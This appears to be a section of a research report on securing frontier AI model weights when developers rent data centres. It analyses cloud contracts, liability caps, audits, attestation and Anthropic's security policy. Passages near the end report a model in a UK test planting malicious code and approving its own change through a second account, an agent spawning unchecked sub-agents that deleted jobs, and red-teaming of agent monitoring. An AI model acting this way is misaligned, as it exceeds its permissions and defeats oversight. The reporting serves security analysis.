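In the models of split hosting, it matters a great deal how much of the loss the host would bear after a theft and how much of the host's security work the developer can check. Contracts are better evidence on both than breaches are, because companies have to settle these terms in advance, while breaches reveal them only by accident.

### What a host owes under standard terms

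The AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026) limits the company's liability to what the customer paid, in the previous 12 months, for the service that gave rise to the claim. It excludes liability for lost profits, lost customers and the value of the customer's content, which would include model weights. Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement, dated March 2019, has a similar 12-month limit and also excludes lost profits. The Microsoft Customer Agreement has a 12-month limit too, according to Law Insider, a library of contract clauses. CoreWeave, a newer host that specialises in renting out accelerators, has the same limit in its *Terms of Service* (2022).

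These hosts promise little about security. AWS promises to use "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers protect their content, but gives no warranty that the content will be secure. CoreWeave gives no such warranty in its standard terms either. The limit is therefore very different from the refunds in the economic models, because a developer would have to show that the host broke a promise and that this caused the loss before it could collect anything.

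Hosts also give credits against future bills when a service goes down. CoreWeave's credits can reach half of a month's bill, provided the customer asks within ten days and sends logs that show the lost connection. Copying a model's weights doesn't interrupt the service, so a developer whose weights were stolen would not be able to claim these credits.

Suppose a theft would cost a developer $50 billion. The next table shows the most a host could owe under AWS's formula, before any exclusions. The fees are illustrative.

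| Service that gave rise to the claim | Fees over 12 months | Cap as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Several large clusters | $10 billion | 20% |
| One cluster | $2 billion | 4% |
| Storage | $20 million | 0.04% |

The cap is tied to fees, and storage costs far less than training, so the cap is lowest when a thief takes the weights from the host's storage. Such a cap also suits accidental deletion better than theft, because a year's fees might pay to retrain a deleted model. After a theft, the developer still has the model but has lost its lead, and the terms exclude most of that loss.

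Customers must indemnify AWS, without a cap, against third-party claims about their use of its services, including activity under their accounts. AWS indemnifies them only against claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property. If people harmed by a stolen model sued AWS, it might try to recover the cost from the developer.

A low cap does the most harm under weakest-link defence. In Varian's model, a host that bears 4 per cent of a $100 million private loss has $4 million at stake. It stops adding effort when the chance of a theft is still 25 per cent, whereas a single owner would reduce it to 2 per cent. If defence instead depends on the sum of the parties' efforts, the chance is only about 1 per cent. These figures assume that the host has no other reason to be careful, such as its reputation.

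A small cap would matter less if the host owed money only for missing a set standard, as in the contract described earlier. In the first worked example, a host that has to refund $4 million after every theft supplies only 0.2 units. If it owes the $4 million only when an auditor finds that it fell short, it will meet a standard as high as 4.2 units, close to the first-best 5. But if only one theft in ten is noticed, the highest standard it will meet falls to 1.3 units. What the companies can observe may therefore matter more than the size of the cap.

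### Two negotiated contracts

A frontier developer can negotiate better terms, but most of these contracts are secret. Two of CoreWeave's are public, with the most sensitive passages removed, because it filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They are its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023, and its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, from May 2025. The OpenAI contract's terms made even its existence confidential, and CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to file it.

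OpenAI rents whole physical machines, known as bare metal, from CoreWeave. The host normally runs no hypervisor beneath the customer's software on such machines, so OpenAI probably controls one more layer than an ordinary cloud customer does. OpenAI is responsible for securing everything it installs, except where CoreWeave's failure to meet agreed security standards causes an incident.

Both contracts have a general liability cap and a separate one for security failures, but the public copies omit the amounts. In OpenAI's contract, the caps do not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of confidentiality. The amount OpenAI could recover after a theft could therefore depend on how a court classified the host's lapse. If the court found only a failure to meet the security standards, the cap would apply and OpenAI could not recover lost revenue. Neither the cap nor the exclusion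 of lost revenue would apply if the court also found a breach of confidentiality.

OpenAI could argue for the second reading. CoreWeave must protect OpenAI's confidential information at least as carefully as its own most important secrets, and it may also have broken that promise if it let a thief reach the weights. Meta could not make this argument, because the parties to its contract agreed that a security failure would not count as a breach of confidentiality. The public part of OpenAI's contract contains no such clause.

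CoreWeave's financial stake in protecting OpenAI's weights is thus hard to know, perhaps even for CoreWeave. Its liability for a theft could be capped or could cover the entire loss, which might exceed everything CoreWeave owns. The exception for gross negligence at least gives a host a reason to supply a minimum level of effort. Suppose the host's cap in the worked example is $20 million and a court would regard anything below 2 units of effort as gross negligence. The host would supply 2 units to keep the cap, instead of the 1 unit that the cap alone would justify. However, courts usually reserve the term for extreme carelessness, so this minimum is probably well below what defending against a state attacker requires.

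The contracts also differ over stolen passwords. CoreWeave accepts no liability if somebody uses Meta's accounts or passwords to take or damage Meta's data, whether or not that person had permission. Under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave may be liable if it broke the security standards or its own staff caused the loss. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, so it may have had less reason to bargain over theft.

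If outsiders sue over an incident that both OpenAI and CoreWeave helped to cause, each company pays in proportion to its fault. They have to agree on how to divide the fault or let a court decide. CoreWeave, as the host, therefore pays for some of the harm to outsiders, but only where the law lets victims claim. Microsoft's failure to trace its stolen key suggests how difficult it could be to divide the fault.

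Another clause covers decisions that nobody foresaw when signing, the problem that Grossman and Hart identified. If OpenAI wants stricter security than the contract requires, CoreWeave has to provide it at cost plus a margin, unless that is impracticable. OpenAI can therefore buy thicker walls or more guards without depending entirely on CoreWeave's goodwill, though it can't buy vigilance as easily.

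The customer's threat to leave is weaker here than in the earlier model, where the customer moves to another host after a theft. Either company can end the contract if the other commits a serious breach and fails to fix it within a set time. A theft alone may not meet that test, particularly if CoreWeave repairs the weakness quickly.

Two contracts with one host are weak evidence of what Amazon, Microsoft or Google has agreed with its largest AI customers. But they show that developers can negotiate much more than the standard terms offer, including a right to test the host's defences.

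### What each side can see

A developer has several ways to look into its host's work. Most of them reveal some effort without changing who pays.

| Check | What the developer learns | What it can miss | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit report | Whether listed controls worked in the auditor's sample | Systems outside the audit, and how alert staff are | Reveals effort |
| US government authorisation | Whether a service meets a published set of controls | Work beyond those controls | Reveals effort |
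| Penetration test | Whether hired attackers found a way in | Routes they did not try, and later changes | Reveals effort |
| Access log | When the host's staff used an approved route to the data | Anyone who avoided that route or altered the log | Reveals effort |
| Key held by the developer | When a machine asked for the key | What happens to the weights once the machine has it | Removes some need for trust |

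An independent accounting firm writes the most common audit report, SOC 2. The host describes its system and controls, such as how it removes the accounts of departing staff. In the more demanding version, the auditor tests samples over several months and lists the failures. The host decides which systems the report covers and may leave out a supplier's work. CoreWeave's promise to OpenAI includes keeping up with industry standards of this kind.

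Passing an audit is useful evidence that a host is careful, but it is rarely decisive. If a careful host passes 95 per cent of the time and a careless one 60 per cent, a developer that thought the two equally likely should raise its probability that the host is careful from 50 per cent to only 61 per cent after a pass. Audits are even less useful for distinguishing an ordinary careful host from one that could withstand an intelligence service, because both would pass.

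FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, requires a common set of controls, tests by an independent assessor and regular reports on known weaknesses. Federal agencies generally have to use authorised services. The hacking group Storm-0558 still read email at the State and Commerce departments, using a key that Microsoft should have retired.

Penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in, more closely resemble a real theft. Customers usually cannot test a host's underlying systems, according to the NSA, but OpenAI may probe and attack CoreWeave's if it takes reasonable care not to cause an incident. OpenAI must promptly hand over the results, which lets CoreWeave fix what OpenAI found. But the results are mostly CoreWeave's confidential information, so OpenAI cannot warn other tenants, and a bad result does little damage to CoreWeave's reputation.

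The host sees much less of the developer. CoreWeave may not look at OpenAI's data and may collect only operating statistics, such as uptime, error rates and security events, that reveal none of that data. OpenAI has to use "commercially reasonable" safeguards for its passwords and its environment, but the main contract gives CoreWeave no matching right to test them. These limits make sense for keeping secrets from the host, but they make it harder to use a contract in which the host's payment depends on the developer's care.

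Access logs and developer-held keys provide narrower evidence. Some hosts let customers see when staff open their data, but the host produces that record. A developer that keeps its encryption keys on its own server can monitor each request to use them and refuse suspicious ones, so it does not have to trust the host's storage staff with a readable copy of the model. It still has to release the key before the host's machines can run the model.

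### Flaws and incidents that stay private

Customers would learn more about a host if they knew which flaws it had found in its own systems. Security researchers and companies give publicly known flaws an identifier in a shared catalogue called CVE. The Atlantic Council brief of March 2026 explains that hosts often don't issue an identifier for a flaw they can fix alone, although the Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended fuller disclosure. In 2024 Microsoft and Google said they would issue identifiers for critical flaws in their clouds, but they decide which flaws are critical.

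The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have already used, but it can include only flaws with identifiers. In March 2026 the list contained 1,551 flaws, compared with 339,010 in the national database. If a state group exploited an undisclosed cloud flaw without an identifier, CISA could not use this list to alert the public.

Hosts can reasonably argue for disclosing less about their security flaws. Customers can't do anything about a flaw that the host has already repaired. A host that searches hard will also find more flaws than a careless one, so customers who only counted disclosures would punish the host that searched hardest. But a rule requiring every host to disclose its flaws and how long each had been open would be fairer and more informative than voluntary disclosure.

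Such a rule would also help customers tell neglect from bad luck. In July 2025 researchers at the security firm Wiz reported a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, software that lets isolated programs use Nvidia's accelerators. An attacker could break out of the isolation, whichever host the customer used. Comparing how quickly each host fixed the flaw would help show which were careless, but according to the Atlantic Council, no system exists for comparing flaws across clouds in this way. The Cyber Safety Review Board compared Microsoft's key handling with its rivals', but the government dissolved the board in early 2025.

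Hosts pay outside researchers to find flaws, but customers learn little from these programmes. Google's cloud programme paid out about $3.6 million in a year. The Atlantic Council notes that such programmes are voluntary and that hosts need not publish the results. It also suspects that some newer AI-focused hosts lack the mature security teams of the largest cloud companies, and that developers short of computing power may accept weaker security to get capacity sooner.

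Companies can also keep actual incidents private. The Atlantic Council cites Oracle's communications about a 2025 incident as an example of how a company can refuse to acknowledge an incident, or fail to be open with customers, when no policy requires openness. A contract can partly close this gap. CoreWeave must notify OpenAI of incidents in writing without undue delay, preserve the evidence and cooperate with the investigation. In the main contract, however, the duty to notify doesn't extend to flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

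Contracts can also keep security incidents secret. CoreWeave cannot tell the press, regulators or other outsiders about a security incident affecting Meta's information without Meta's approval, unless data-protection rules require it. This weakens the reputational pressure that Rich and others rely on to keep hosts careful, and leaves other tenants unaware of a danger they may share.

### Checking a machine from a distance

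Confidential computing also gives a developer a way to check some of the host's machines without relying on the host's reports. A procedure called remote attestation lets the developer confirm that the chip is encrypting the program's memory before it sends the key to the weights. A typical exchange has six steps:

1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and issues a certificate that vouches for it.
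2. When the protected program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. The developer sends a random number, which prevents anyone from replying with an old report.
4. The processor signs a report containing that number, the fingerprint and its security settings.
5. The developer checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and the fingerprint against the one it expects. It checks the accelerator in a similar way.
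6. If everything matches, the developer's server sends the key in a form that only the protected program can read.

If a host's administrator replaced the software or turned off the encryption, the attestation report would change and the developer would withhold the key. Attestation therefore lets the developer check one part of the host's work without trusting the host's administrators. The developer has to trust the chip maker instead. It also has to trust its own software, because a fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show whether it has flaws.

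Keeping the list of expected fingerprints up to date also takes work. Each firmware update changes the fingerprint, so the developer has to approve the new version before the host can install it without interrupting the model. Slow approval could leave a known flaw unpatched for longer.

The greatest known weakness is physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to recover keys that Intel processors use to sign their reports. Anyone with such a key can forge a report that protection is on when it is off. The researchers showed that the attack could also defeat the checks on Nvidia's accelerators. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their designs.

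An attacker has to open a server to use the device, which is hard for a remote hacker but routine for a technician. A developer can reduce the risk of forged reports by accepting reports only from the chips installed in its own cluster. It then needs a reliable record of those chips, and someone has to watch the building.

Attestation reduces the danger from a dishonest administrator working remotely, but guards, cameras and checks on technicians matter as much as before. These are the measures the developer finds hardest to observe.

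### Google's "shared fate"

Google offers what it calls shared fate as an improvement on the shared responsibility model. The offer is mainly help before a breach, although the name suggests that Google would suffer along with the customer after one. In ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, Nick Godfrey of Google Cloud describes a team that works with customers on their move to the cloud, guidance on securing particular kinds of work, and products that are secure by default. He does not mention any payment by Google after a breach.

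Shared fate therefore moves work from the customer to the host but does not change who bears the loss. Moving the work can still be valuable, since safer default settings would have helped in the Snowflake thefts. In the same article, Ryan Kalember of the security firm Proofpoint says Amazon now makes it very hard to leave a storage container open to the public by mistake. He also says hosts do not like to overrule their customers' settings, even risky ones.

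A frontier developer probably gains less than an ordinary customer from this help, because it employs specialists and builds much of its system itself. It might gain more from the close contact between the two security teams, if that lets each team see what the other is doing.

### Which company has the legal duty

EU law puts the main duty to protect frontier models on the developer. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" (the Act's term for the most capable models) must secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can show that they comply. A developer that rents its machines must therefore secure infrastructure it does not own, and has to pass that duty on through its contract with the host.

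Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code as developers of their own models, so their signatures do not make them responsible under it for a customer's weights. A fine under the AI Act would also fall on the developer, which already bears most of the loss. Like Capital One's fine, it would widen the gap between the developer's stake and the cloud provider's.

General cybersecurity law reaches hosts more directly. According to the Atlantic Council, the EU's NIS2 Directive extended security duties to 18 critical sectors, including cloud and data-centre companies. The maximum fine for the most important companies must be at least 2 per cent of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher. For a host with a turnover of $300 billion, 2 per cent would be $6 billion, far more than a liability cap based on one customer's storage fees. The directive moves some of the loss to the host,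 and its reporting rules can reveal incidents. However, its general standard of appropriate security was not written for frontier model weights, many of which are stored in data centres outside the EU.

In 2022, the US Congress passed a law to create the country's first mandatory system for reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. The Atlantic Council reported in March 2026 that the final rule had been delayed until May. Under a reporting duty, the government could learn about thefts that a developer and its host would prefer to keep quiet, but the reports would not show how carefully either company had worked beforehand.

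## Frontier developers compared by who hosts their models

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from other companies, while Google, Meta and xAI run large data centres of their own. These five American developers therefore offer a rough comparison between split and single-owner hosting.

### Where the weights are

As of 2026, OpenAI's main hosts are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The computing power OpenAI uses grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

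Anthropic has more hosts. Converge Digest, a trade publication, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and SpaceXAI. (SpaceXAI is xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.)

| Developer | Who runs the data centres | Hosts that also build rival models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Microsoft |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and SpaceXAI | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI |
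| Google | Google | None |
| Meta | Mainly Meta, with some capacity rented from CoreWeave and Google | Google |
| xAI | Mainly xAI and its parent, SpaceX | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that rent, are also paying for new data centres. Fierce Network's *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?* describes Anthropic's project with Fluidstack and mentions it alongside Stargate, OpenAI's building programme. Such projects do not necessarily end split hosting. If Fluidstack's employees guard the building and repair the machines, Anthropic still depends on effort it cannot see, although it may have more say over matters the contract leaves out.

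In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all the capacity of a competitor's data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia accelerators (Ji, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). Being the only tenant protects Anthropic from intruders who break in through another customer's account, but not from SpaceX itself.

The worked example assumed that a theft always costs the host money, but a host that competes with its tenant could gain from one. Suppose the host bears half of the $100 million loss and would win $40 million of new business after a theft. It then has only $10 million at stake, so it supplies 0.5 units of effort instead of 2.5, and the chance of a theft rises from 45 to 47 per cent. Investing in the tenant has the opposite effect, because the host then also loses if a theft harms the tenant. Amazon and Google have invested billions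 of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI.

### Which thieves Anthropic tries to stop

All five developers have published safety policies, and so have Microsoft and Amazon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests AI models, treats the security of weights as one of the elements these policies share. Anthropic's policy listed the kinds of thieves it was meant to stop, and outsiders have argued in public about what the list means.

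The list was part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for Anthropic's more capable models. The table shows its scope under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

| Possible thief | Did ASL-3 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorists | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| Insiders with no access to systems that process the weights | Yes |
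| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No |
| Insiders working for a state | No |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten other groups with state-level resources | No |

Anthropic widened the exclusions for insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced that ASL-3 protections were in force. Until then the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that its main concern at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft by one of a few employees. For models that automate AI research, it worried about sabotage by the model itself, which generally does not require stealing the weights.

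This reasoning counts some external harms but leaves out others, such as the danger that a foreign government might use stolen weights to speed up its own AI research, which Thiergart and colleagues identify as a growing motive for theft. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does address that danger. It says that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, developers should be able to show that theft would not help even groups backed by leading states cause a catastrophe. It says this would probably require security close to RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading state hacking groups.

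However, version 3.4 presents SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to research stronger ones. In April 2026 it announced that it had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects, which explore defences against the best-resourced attackers. The policy's goals for such work are public targets, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The old policy was stricter. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it specified the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause.

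Anthropic made the change in February 2026, citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The argument partly applies to weight security, because a state that fails to steal one model may steal an equally good one elsewhere. But a developer that falls behind on security still bears its private loss, so it still has a reason to protect itself. Anthropic also says that if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

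Under the recommendations, companies in a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. This would matter to a developer whose hosts are also its competitors. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, Anthropic would no longer need to defend against them under this standard, though their staff would still have physical access to its models.

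### The dispute over the hosts' staff

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of probably breaking its own policy in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). He pointed out that ASL-3 required protection against corporate espionage teams and did not exempt teams at the companies that host Claude. Customers can use Claude in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. From this, he inferred that copies of the weights sit in a large number of ordinary data centres.

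Habryka argued that a team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's support, could alter the access logs, open a machine and read the weights from its memory. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in the buildings or access logs that the host could not falsify. He also pointed out that most of the recommendations in an Anthropic paper on running models securely on somebody else's machines were not standard practice in data centres.

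Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope because the May 2025 change had excluded sophisticated insiders. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners.

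Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka thought the word meant Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors. Karnofsky cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which he thought supported a broader reading that could include people at other companies who have authorised access. Habryka estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threats the policy protects against, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky believed most of the people excluded worked at Anthropic.

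Later in the thread, Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves. The policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights", and he did not know why it used that wording. Habryka noticed that Karnofsky's narrower meaning weakens Anthropic's defence. Hardly anybody at a host has permission to access the weights, so a thief there would usually not be a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic's promise to stop corporate espionage would apply after all. Whether Anthropic was keeping that promise would then depend on how hard such a theft would be. Karnofsky guessed it would be quite difficult but said he was not confident.

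Another commenter defended the hosts by citing Amazon's Nitro System. Amazon designed the system so that no Amazon employee can access customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps in those claims. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to the hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Both points can be right, because a design that stops every administrator who logs in may not stop a technician with a device like the one used in TEE.fail. However, researchers demonstrated that attack on other companies' chips.

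Habryka thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three hosts had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He also described a scenario in which an attempt would start to look profitable. In it, 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing Claude would make Microsoft ten percentage points more likely to have it. The theft would then be worth 3 per cent of the company's value on average. With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, it would be profitable only if exposure cost less than 30 per cent of the company's value.

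Max Hodak objected on Twitter that executives do not make such calculations about a crime that could send them to prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers cheated on emissions tests with much less to gain. Hodak seems closer to the truth about a theft ordered by top executives, since many people would have to keep it secret. But Habryka reads the policy more accurately, since it promised protection against corporate spies whether or not they had a strong motive.

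A state attacker would not need an executive's support, because an intelligence service could recruit or blackmail one technician at a host. Anthropic's policy excluded insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. Another commenter noted that criminals could also exploit this exclusion, because hackers often break in by taking over the account of someone who already has access. A developer that does not defend against its insiders is therefore more exposed to outsiders too.

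One commenter suggested that weak security might be good for the world, because developers would hesitate to spend $100 billion training a model that others could steal, and rival countries could inspect stolen weights for dangers. If so, the external harm from a theft would be smaller than assumed in the earlier examples. However, a government that steals a model to inspect it could also use it.

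Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording, but also said the policy was probably too detailed. Version 3.4 no longer contains the disputed list, and does not define "insider" or mention a host's employees in its security recommendations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. That review would be more useful if the policy stated what a host's staff must be unable to do.

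### How far current practice falls short

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on it, says that sophisticated insiders and states using newly discovered flaws remain out of scope. Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar of protecting against these attackers. The statement covers single-owner developers too, although Anthropic has limited knowledge of its competitors' defences.

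*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay in a security newsletter, reaches a similar judgement from outside. It rates frontier companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates but is two levels below what would be needed to stop a state's top-priority operations. The estimate is broad and treats the companies as a group, so it cannot be used to rank them.

Anthropic's risk report lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on how fast data can leave, approval by two people before anyone gets access, hardware keys for logging in, and hourly checks on the identity of privileged cloud users. All ten restrict software, accounts or networks, and none covers the guards, cameras or technicians in a host's building. The public version also hides caveats on six of the controls and doesn't identify which six.

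In October 2024, Anthropic published plans that included planting fake copies of its model weights to alert staff when an intruder touches them. These decoys could help detect a careful thief who copies the real weights and leaves the originals in place, but only if the thief searches through files. A technician who reads a running machine's memory would never encounter the decoys.

Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder for three reasons. New computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security is uneven, AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defences can mature, and other ways of copying a model are becoming harder. If a rival can no longer train its own model on millions of Claude's answers, for example, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

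A test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 illustrates the second reason. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, the model hid malicious code in a genuine fix to open-source software and used a second account to approve its own change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its model was running without cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Approval by two people is one of the ten controls on Anthropic's weights. Faking a second employee would be much harder than faking an account on a public website, but the attack shows why the second approver has to be a verified person.

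Nevo warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. SL3 defences may therefore stop fewer criminals over time, even if nobody weakens them. At the highest security level, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known, so a developer cannot prepare by studying published attacks alone.

The effort to reach SL5 does include the hosts. The task force that Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner had about 40 members in May 2025, according to her talk *Security*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* now lists more than 50 participants, including data centre operators, chip suppliers and decision-makers from AI developers. A shared standard could specify what a developer should demand from its host, but would not determine who pays for those measures.

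### Leaks, intrusions and outside checks

In the best-known leak of a model's weights, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta gave the model to approved researchers in February 2023. Nobody had to break into a data centre because Meta had chosen to share the files, so its ownership of data centres offered no protection.

Other incidents exposed a developer's secrets or let outsiders use a model. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private details of its technology. In 2024 US prosecutors accused a Google engineer of copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. That case is a warning about single-owner hosting, because Google controlled the network and the files and employed the engineer.

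In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic, but neither develop nor host its models, exploited a flaw to obtain a key to those models. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it and said that nobody had reached the weights.

In another incident, this time on the developer's side, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff discovered what had happened. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. A company that owned both the model and the infrastructure hosting it could have made the same error, since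 the agents ran under the developer's own accounts and instructions.

Outsiders can check little of this. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only if its models have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also demand a review, but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A separate review about once a year checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not how well they work.

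In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A developer would learn much more about the security of its weights from a similar exercise against a host's data centre than from a review of documents.

### Do single owners look better protected?

Using several hosts creates more copies of the weights and more places to attack. Suppose each of Anthropic's six hosts would independently keep a particular attacker out 98 per cent of the time. An attacker who tried all six would succeed about 11 per cent of the time. For that chance to fall to 2 per cent, each host would have to fail only about once in 300 attempts. If the hosts shared a weakness, such as a flaw in the same Nvidia software, they would tend to fail together, and the combined chance would lie between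 2 and 11 per cent.

This risk comes from running the model in more places rather than from renting. Google would also increase its risk if it served Gemini from more of its own buildings, though it could impose the same rules on all of them. Anthropic has to negotiate with six companies, and the least secure of them may determine how safe the weights are.

Using several hosts also has an advantage, because a developer that already runs its models in six clouds can compare them and move work away from a careless one. This makes its threat to leave more believable and gives each host more to lose from being careless. The threat is weaker when computing capacity is scarce, and Converge Digest reports that Anthropic has at times lacked enough capacity to keep Claude available at peak demand.

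Even complete information about thefts from the five developers would prove little. Suppose thieves had stolen weights only from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that rent. Thieves picking two of the five developers at random would choose that pair one time in ten. A real list would be even harder to interpret, because thieves prefer valuable models and developers may not notice a theft.

The companies also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of who hosts their models. If Google's weights turned out to be safer than OpenAI's, the reason might be that Google owns its data centres, but it might equally be Google's size or the security it built after Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009. Meta and xAI also own data centres, but they did not have Google's long experience of selling secure cloud services.

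Comparing models inside one data centre would be more informative. Google's data centres hold both Claude and Gemini, and where the two run on similar machines under the same guards, most differences in company size and culture disappear. An inspector could check whether Google restricts technicians' access equally for both models, repairs their machines equally fast and investigates alarms about them with the same urgency. Colossus 1 allows a comparison over time, since the same company could have guarded it more or less carefully after a competitor's models replaced its own. Both comparisons would need records that only the host and its tenant can access.
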